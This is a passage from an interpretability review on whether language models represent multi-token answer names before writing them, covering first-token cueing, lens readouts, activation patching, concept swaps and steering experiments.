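| Word pairs or different items | Compare "York" after "New" with "York" as the first token of an answer about the English city, using equally well-known facts | Word pairs: it appears much earlier after "New". Different items: it appears at about the same layer. |

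These tests should use the logit lens alongside the tuned lens, which might produce the word-pair pattern by itself.

### Supplying the first token

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested how many factual errors come from a failure to start the answer. Their method, First-Token Cueing, places the first token of the correct answer at the start of the model's response and lets the model continue. They applied it to 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of English questions. For answers of two or more tokens, the cue corrected 22% to 49% of a model's errors, and at least 40% in all but the three weakest models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it corrected 46% of the errors but also turned 5.5% of the right answers into wrong ones.

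In Llama-3.1-8B, uncertainty, measured as entropy, was also highest at the first answer token and fell sharply afterward. Some drop is expected because the start of an answer restricts what can follow. More surprisingly, entropy at the first token distinguished right from wrong answers nearly as well as average entropy over the whole answer, while entropy at the second or third token did much worse.

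The benefit depended on which token the model received. Here are the effects on all questions, including those with single-token answers, for which the correct cue is the whole answer:

| Start of the response | Models tested | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first token | 16 | about +18 on average |
| Random token | 16 | −22.7 on average |
| Plausible but wrong first token | Llama-3.1 8B and 70B | −7 to −15, depending on the dataset |
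| "Given the question, my answer is:" | Llama-3.1 8B | −0.7 to +0.8, depending on the dataset |

(For the plausible wrong token, the figures cover only questions where the model had a likely alternative to the correct one.)

A correct token could also help by giving away part of the answer. A model asked to name an Olympic host city beginning with "P" might answer Paris. To test this, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, and tried each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's. Every token was the right cue for one question and the wrong cue for another. They chose questions for which none of the model's likely first tokens matched the start of the correct answer, and compared cues to which the model assigned similar probabilities. In the four models tested, the continuation had lower entropy after the right cue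 than after the wrong one for 60% to 67% of questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

This is evidence against word pairs as the whole explanation. If "New" led to "York" regardless of the question, the token's usual continuations would count equally on both sides and there would be no preference. Cues also helped when several answers shared them. For questions where none of the model's likely first tokens was correct, Sok and colleagues compared cueing with the best result from any of those tokens. Cueing did better by 10 to 16 points when 2 to 20 answers in the dataset shared the cue, and by about 8 points when only one answer had it. The model must have used the question to choose among the names that fit the cue.

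The results also fit poorly with read-back. In these cases, Llama-3.1-8B would have started its answer with a different token, so it had not settled on the correct name. Yet when given the correct first token, it completed the name correctly in 40% of them. The earlier states may have contained traces of several names, including the correct one, but the model could complete a name without having chosen it in advance.

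Cueing experiments can show which token is hardest to get right, but not how many layers the model takes to predict it. The output entropy could be the same whether the model reaches an uncertain distribution by layer 5 and keeps it to the end or has no useful prediction until layer 31. The two studies also cover different answers, since Gupta and colleagues' main results include only correct ones and cueing is mostly informative about errors. To connect them, one could decode the same facts with and without a cue and check whether uncertain first tokens have later first-crossing layers than confident ones. One could also check whether "York" appears at the same layer when a cue supplies "New" as when the model generates it.

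### Names that the model gets wrong

In Gupta and colleagues' separate analysis of wrong answers, later tokens still mostly appeared at earlier layers than first tokens. But on average, multi-token answers no longer took more layers than single-token ones.

The wrong answers may allow a fairer comparison of token order within a name than the main analysis does. The model wrote each wrong answer in a single continuation, so the same names should supply both the first and the later tokens. The paper gives no counts for this analysis, but if the samples match, the order can't come from comparing different facts. The result also shows that later tokens can appear early without correct recall. This is consistent with the explanations based on few continuations and word pairs, and also with read-back if the model retrieved the wrong name as a whole.

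The other gap disappears when the model's answer is wrong, which is a problem for Gupta and colleagues' explanation of it. They suggest that multi-token answers may take more layers because the model has to anticipate the tokens that complete them. But the model has to complete wrong names too, so wrong answers should show the same gap. They propose that the gap disappears because recalling a false fact takes less effort. A simpler possibility is that wrong answers tend to be common names, whatever their length, so the first tokens of longer answers are no longer at a disadvantage. One could test this by comparing "New York" as a wrong answer about the capital of the United States with "New York" as a correct answer about the statue.

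### Objects that a model fails to name

The cueing results suggest that a model often has some information about a name that it fails to write. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) looked for such information in the states of three small models, using AI agents to write the test items and run the experiments. The models read descriptions of 200 objects, with the objects' names left out. Qwen2-0.5B named 30 of the objects, SmolLM2-1.7B 148 and Phi-3-mini 138. They failed to name another 65, 33 and 39 objects, respectively, but could pick the right description of each from four options.

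One test compared the state after a description with the state after the object's name, and ranked that name against ten control names. Another used the logit lens to rank the first token of each name. A third copied the state from the last position of the prompt into a run with no description, and measured the change in the log probability of the name. The table gives the range across the three models. For the first two tests, the score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct name, so 1 is perfect and chance is 0.27:

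| Test | Halfway through the layers | Three-quarters of the way |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the state after the name | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.68 to 0.90 |
| Logit lens | 0.28 to 0.30 | 0.39 to 0.62 |
| Copied state, gain over unrelated objects | 0.06 to 0.15 nats | 4.6 to 13.1 nats |
| Copied state, gain over a similar object | −0.20 to −0.01 nats | 0.7 to 4.3 nats |

A gain of 0.7 nats doubles the probability of the name. A single state from halfway through the layers barely helped the model write the right name, even though its similarity to the name's own state was already above chance. The late gains are consistent with *Relation Before Entity*, where entity information also arrives late. They also suggest that a name's first token can appear late because the final position lacks usable information until then.

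To study failures, Cárdenas Piepereit matched objects a model could not name with objects it could, using familiarity and other features. The similarity scores did not differ significantly between the two groups in any model. But copying the states of an entire description helped less for the unnamed objects, by 1.5 to 2.5 nats relative to unrelated descriptions. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that when naming fails, the model has less information about the name but still has some. The copying test is weak evidence for this, because copying all of a description's states is close to giving the model the description itself.

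Another test measured how consistently a description and its paraphrase led to similar states, and compared unnamed objects with named ones. The results were mixed. In Phi-3-mini, consistency was about the same for both. In SmolLM2-1.7B, it was lower for unnamed objects, but the difference did not hold up in further checks. Qwen2-0.5B had only 15 matched pairs, too few for a conclusion.

The study does not follow the later tokens of a name through the layers, so it can't show whether the failures occur at the first token. Cárdenas Piepereit planned, but did not run, tests giving the models hints such as an initial letter or first syllable. Those tests would have allowed a more direct comparison with First-Token Cueing.

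## Whether a decoded name is used by the model

If a lens ranks "New York City" first at "in", the later layers may use that content to produce "York", or they may produce it from "New" and the subject alone. The readout is the same in both cases, so researchers test which is true by changing the state during a run, letting the remaining layers compute as usual, and checking whether the output changes as expected from the readout.

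### Four ways to edit a state

Each method overwrites one or more states partway through a run. Causal masking confines the effects to the edited position and later ones.

Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with the hidden state from the same layer and position in another run. To test whether the hidden state at "Dallas" matters in a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, one runs the same question about Oakland and copies the hidden state at "Oakland" into the Dallas run. If the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento, the copied hidden state contains something that determines the answer. Patching does not show what that is, because it replaces the entire hidden state at once.

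Ablation removes only the part of the state that lies along one direction, such as a lens's direction for "Texas". For a direction $d$ of length 1,

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d.$$

Swapping replaces one concept with another. The version in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* puts the two directions in a matrix $V$, measures how much of each the state contains, and exchanges the two amounts:

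$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big).$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which corrects for overlap between the directions, and $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. *MicroLens* removes the old word's component and adds $s$ times as much of the new word, where $s$ is the edit strength. Steering only adds a vector, scaled by a chosen factor.

Suppose that a state has three components, that "Texas" is the first direction and "California" the second, and that the state is (3, 1, 2). All values are invented:

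| Edit | New state |
|---|---|
| Patching in a state of (1, 4, 0) from the Oakland run | (1, 4, 0) |
| Ablating "Texas" | (0, 1, 2) |
| Exchanging the amounts of "Texas" and "California" | (1, 3, 2) |
| Removing "Texas" and adding "California" at strength 4 | (0, 13, 2) |
| Steering toward "California" with a factor of 2 | (3, 3, 2) |

An edit can fail even if the model uses the information, because the lens's direction may not match the one the model uses, or another position may hold the same information. A successful edit shows that later layers respond to the new content, but it is weaker evidence that they rely on such content in ordinary runs, especially if the edit moves the state far outside its usual range.

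### "Texas" at two positions

In the Dallas question mentioned earlier ("Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is"), the J-lens shows "Texas" not only at "Dallas" but also at the last token, "is", from layer 23, three layers before "Austin". *MicroLens* tested both positions in Gemma-3-4B by swapping the state for another one, using 25 US questions that the model answers correctly. It also ran the test on 30 questions about the capital of the country containing a given city. A swap succeeded if the model gave the capital of the new state or country:

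| Edit | US questions | World questions |
|---|---|---|
| State or country swapped at the city token, J-lens directions | 92% | 98% |
| The same swap with logit lens directions | 38% | 25% |
| City swapped at the city token, J-lens directions | 65% | 85% |
| State or country swapped at the last token, J-lens directions | at most 8% | at most 22% |

Random edits never succeeded. Swapping the state names along their J-lens directions at the city token worked about as often as copying that token's whole activation vector from the other question, so the J-lens directions captured most of the information there that affected the answer.

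Patching the city token's state from the Oakland run into the Dallas run changed the answer only through layer 24, while patching the last token's state changed it only from layer 25 on. *MicroLens* concludes that the model computes the capital from the "Texas" at the city token, and that the "Texas" at the last token can be decoded but is not used.

Calling the name "unused" is a little too strong. On the Dallas question, the swap at the last token made the model answer "California", the name of the state instead of its capital, so the later layers did respond to the edit. (One figure caption in the paper says the answer stayed "Austin", but the main text and another figure give "California".) The last token's hidden state may also have contained the capital before the J-lens could show it. Copying the whole hidden state changed the answer from layer 25, whereas the capital typically entered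 the J-lens's top five at layer 27.

The world questions show that inferring steps from the order in which words appear can be misleading. Swapping the country at the city token redirected 98% of the answers, so the country mattered at that position. The ranks at the last token did not reveal this step. The capital appeared there no later than the country in 77% of cases, which would suggest a memorized link from city to capital. Trajectories at "in" could miss steps at "Liberty" in the same way.

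### States that matter but cannot be read

The opposite failure is that a state affects the answer but a lens cannot show the relevant content. *MicroLens* found this in prompts that ask for a word's antonym or its French translation. At layer 4, the J-lens ranked the word only about 200th at the word's own position. Swaps along lens directions succeeded in at most 7% of cases, but copying the word's whole state from another prompt succeeded in 80% for antonyms and 88% for translations.

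The J-lens averages over contexts, and a word with many meanings has different effects in different contexts. Consistent with this, words with more dictionary senses had worse ranks (correlations of 0.45 for antonyms and 0.71 for translations). The J-lens decoded country names much better, ranking a country first or second at its own position from layer 1 on. Swapping one country's J-lens direction for another's produced the new country's capital in 73% of cases. Swapping logit lens directions at the same layer did so in only 2%, although these directions worked better for making the model output a chosen word at the last token.

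Gurnee and colleagues found a similar case in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the model continues a text with lines of fixed width, it breaks each line at about the right column, so it must keep track of the line's length. Yet the J-lens showed no numbers during this task, and swapping the directions for counts in the forties with those for the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked for the length of a line, the J-lens did show numbers, and the same swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. The model can therefore use a quantity without representing it along the directions that the J-lens reads.

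### Steering toward capitals

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a much larger gap between reading and steering for function vectors, which make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without examples in the prompt. Nadaf averaged the last token's state over 15 prompts with five worked examples each, then subtracted the average over 15 prompts without examples. Adding the resulting vector to the last token's state should have an effect similar to that of the examples.

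In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, adding the function vector at layer 4 gave the right capital in 88.0% of cases with the best of eight prompt wordings, after a search over layers and strengths. The average over the wordings was 66.5%. Without steering, the logit lens had the capital among its top ten tokens in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer. Nadaf interprets such gaps as evidence that function vectors work through parts of the state that the model's output step cannot read.

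The 88.0% and 5.6% measure different things. The lens decoded runs without the vector, in which the model named the capital only 8% of the time, so there may have been few capitals for it to find. The steering test also counted a capital anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens test counted only one specific token as the next one.

When Nadaf applied the lens to steered runs, the capital was still in the top ten in at most 7.8% of cases. This result is odd because the layers tested include the last one, where the logit lens gives the model's output. If the steered model had written the capital immediately in 88% of cases, the lens would have shown it at least that often. Perhaps the model usually wrote something else first, such as a line break. The test may also have checked for the wrong version of the token, since "Paris" with and without a leading space are different tokens. Either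 way, the low figure does not show that the capital was hidden in the middle layers.

The tuned lens also scored 5.6%, but this was a restricted version that could only rescale each component of the state and add a constant, which takes about 8,000 learned numbers per layer instead of roughly 17 million. Such a diagonal map cannot rotate a state, so it cannot correct one of the main problems the full tuned lens was designed to fix. Nadaf also trained it to reproduce the last state instead of the output probabilities.

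At layer 2, a small neural network trained to read capitals from unsteered states ranked the correct capital in its top ten 39.6% of the time. A copy trained on shuffled answers scored 27 percentage points lower, so the first network had found some real information about capitals. The test set had only about ten countries.

A function vector is also the same for every country, so it can't contain "Paris" or "Tokyo". It works more like an instruction to name the capital, and the model still has to get the country from the prompt. The study is good evidence that a vector can control an answer without resembling it, but it doesn't show whether the state at "in" contains "York" in an unreadable form.

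Steering and reading usually gave the same result across 12 tasks and six models. With a threshold of 10% for each, both succeeded in 58 of the 72 task-model combinations, only steering in ten, only reading in three, and neither in one.

Nadaf also cites earlier work in which steering acted through "dormant pathways", separate from where the information appeared to be stored. This is another reason not to treat a successful edit as proof of how the model normally computes an answer.

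### Swaps and ablations in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Claude uses the unstated concepts that the J-lens reveals. The model answered 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they swapped the unstated concept "spider" for "ant" at every position, it answered 6. On 50 similar two-step questions, the swap made the predicted new answer the model's top answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

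The direction for "spider" might already contain some of the answer, 8, in which case the swap would just replace one answer with another. Comparing swaps of the intermediate concept with direct swaps of the answer tests this possibility. The concept swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it computes the answer.

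Ablating the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output distribution about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as ablating the logit lens or tuned lens direction.

In another test, Gurnee and colleagues identified a concept without using the J-lens, by averaging the model's states over prompts that imply the concept in different ways. They then split the average into a part made from 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder while holding the concept's J-lens components at their original values, the success rate fell to 6%. Most of the remainder's effect therefore seems to depend on later layers writing the concept back into J-lens directions.

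Whether the model uses a readable concept also depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in a language that the text never named. "Spanish" was readable in all four kinds of task they tried. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or an author who wrote in it. The swap had almost no effect when the model continued the passage or checked it for a sentence in another language. A high rank for a word, even at the same position, therefore does not show that the current task depends on it.

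They also ablated the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position over a range of layers. To avoid deleting the answer itself, they spared the directions for the model's ten most likely output tokens. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions dropped to near zero, while scores on MMLU's multiple-choice questions barely changed. On TriviaQA, where the model must write the answer itself, the ablated Sonnet 4.5 scored well below an unmodified Haiku 4.5. Producing a fact may therefore depend more on these directions than recognizing one does, although the two tests also contain different questions.

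Testing whether the model uses a whole name requires a direction for the whole name, because a swap along the direction for the token "New" could not distinguish New York from New Orleans.

### Swapping multi-token concepts

Gong and colleagues ran such a test on the paired prompts from their readout benchmark, using the directions that Concept Lens derives from a fixed text containing the phrase. In each trial, they removed one concept's direction from the state, added the other's, and checked whether the answer shifted toward that of the other prompt. They scaled the added direction to match how strongly its concept was present in the other prompt's state. They tested each of the 1,200 pairs both ways, for a total of 2,400 trials per model.

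They scored a trial as a clean swap if the other prompt's answer entered the top ten and the original answer left it. Averaged over the five models, the results for the J-lens version were as follows, with the template lens for comparison:

| Edit | Other prompt's answer in the top ten | Original answer still in the top ten | Clean swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the old concept and add the new one | 46% | 16% | 40% |
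| Add the new concept only | 40% | 32% | 28% |
| Remove the old concept only | 5% | 36% | 1% |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 3% | 94% | 1% |
| Remove and add, template lens directions | 16% | 65% | 5% |

The R-lens version gave similar results. Clean swaps with the J-lens version ranged from 16% in Qwen3.6-27B to 59% in Llama-3.3-70B.

Removing the old concept without adding the new one often suppressed the original answer but rarely promoted the new answer. Adding the new concept did promote its answer, so the directions contain specific information that later layers can use. Adding a random direction of the same size had little effect, so the new concept's effect is probably not due to general damage. Removal had no equivalent control, so damage could account for some of the drop in original answers.

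As with the readout scores, a closely related concept such as "neutron star" would be a stricter control than a random direction. The top-ten standard is also lenient, because the model may still output a third answer even when this standard is met.

These trials concern intermediate concepts, not the final answer. They make it plausible that a state can contain a usable multi-token concept before the model has written any of it, but they do not show that the model uses such a state to write the later tokens of the name.

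### Patching in the fact-recall study

In the patching experiment described earlier, Gupta and colleagues copied states from a sentiment task into multiple-choice questions and did not test fact recall. The tuned lens predicted the layer from which the copied state controlled the kind of answer, except in Llama3-8B, where the predicted layer was too late.

The mismatch may reflect the prediction rule more than the model. The rule required the top four tokens to be exactly A, B, C and D, or the top two to be exactly "positive" and "negative", so a single lowercase letter or the word "neutral" was enough to delay the prediction. A looser rule might have matched the model's behavior better, but small details of a readout can shift the layer it identifies.

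The experiment also recorded only which set of options the output belonged to, not whether a state from a negative review made the model answer "negative". Because it scored a single choice among fixed options, it did not test whether the state that produces "New" also helps to produce "York".

### A test with a shared first token

Patching between two facts whose answers share a first token, the control suggested earlier for read-back, would address that question directly. The Statue of Liberty is in New York City, and the French Quarter is in New Orleans. With "New" in the text in both cases, a change at "in" cannot affect the second token by changing the first. The test would work as follows:

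1. Choose pairs of facts that the model completes correctly without help, with prompts of equal length in tokens.
2. Run the French Quarter prompt and save the state at "in" after every layer.
3. Run the Statue of Liberty prompt with "New" added at the end, and replace the states at "in" with the saved ones from layer $\ell$ upward.
4. At the position of "New", compare the probabilities of "York" and "Orleans", and repeat for every $\ell$.

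Replacing only one layer's state would be a weaker test, because later attention blocks at "in" could bring back information about the statue.

Let $\Delta$ be the log of the probability of "York" divided by that of "Orleans". The share of the difference between the two prompts that the patch transfers is

$$E_\ell = \frac{\Delta_{\text{statue}} - \Delta_{\text{patched}}}{\Delta_{\text{statue}} - \Delta_{\text{quarter}}}.$$

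In a made-up example, the statue prompt gives "York" a probability of 0.90 and "Orleans" 0.05, while the French Quarter prompt gives them 0.04 and 0.92. If the patched run gives 0.60 and 0.35, the three values of $\Delta$ are 2.89, −3.14 and 0.54, so the patch transfers 39% of the difference. No attention block reads the last layer's state, so patching only that layer must transfer nothing, and any transfer indicates an error.

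A clear effect would mean that the state at "in" contains information that helps to select "York" over "Orleans". That information could still be about the subject rather than the name. The copied state may contain "French Quarter", and the model could use that to retrieve "Orleans" at the next position. One control would use a source prompt such as "The French Quarter is famous for", which mentions the subject without asking where it is. If its last state shifts the prediction just as much, information about the subject is probably enough. Swapping only the whole-name directions for "New York City" and "New Orleans" at "in" would test the decoded name more selectively. Copying a state from a prompt about another landmark in New York City would show whether patching does general damage, since the prediction should remain "York".

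If the patch has no effect, the state at "in" may still contain the name, because the model can attend directly from "New" to "Liberty". Blocking that attention, as Geva and colleagues did at the answering position, would show whether the model can use the state at "in" instead. If "York" remains likely with that attention blocked, and the patch now changes the prediction to "Orleans", then the state at "in" contains information that the model can use but does not normally need.

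The layer at which the effect disappears would help interpret the trajectories in Pythia-6.9B, where the first tokens of three-token answers reach rank 1 around layer 27. If patching from layer 5 upward has an effect but patching from layer 16 upward has none, the information that matters for "York" comes from the states after layers 5 to 15. Information needed for the second token would then be present more than ten layers before the tuned lens ranks the first token at the top.
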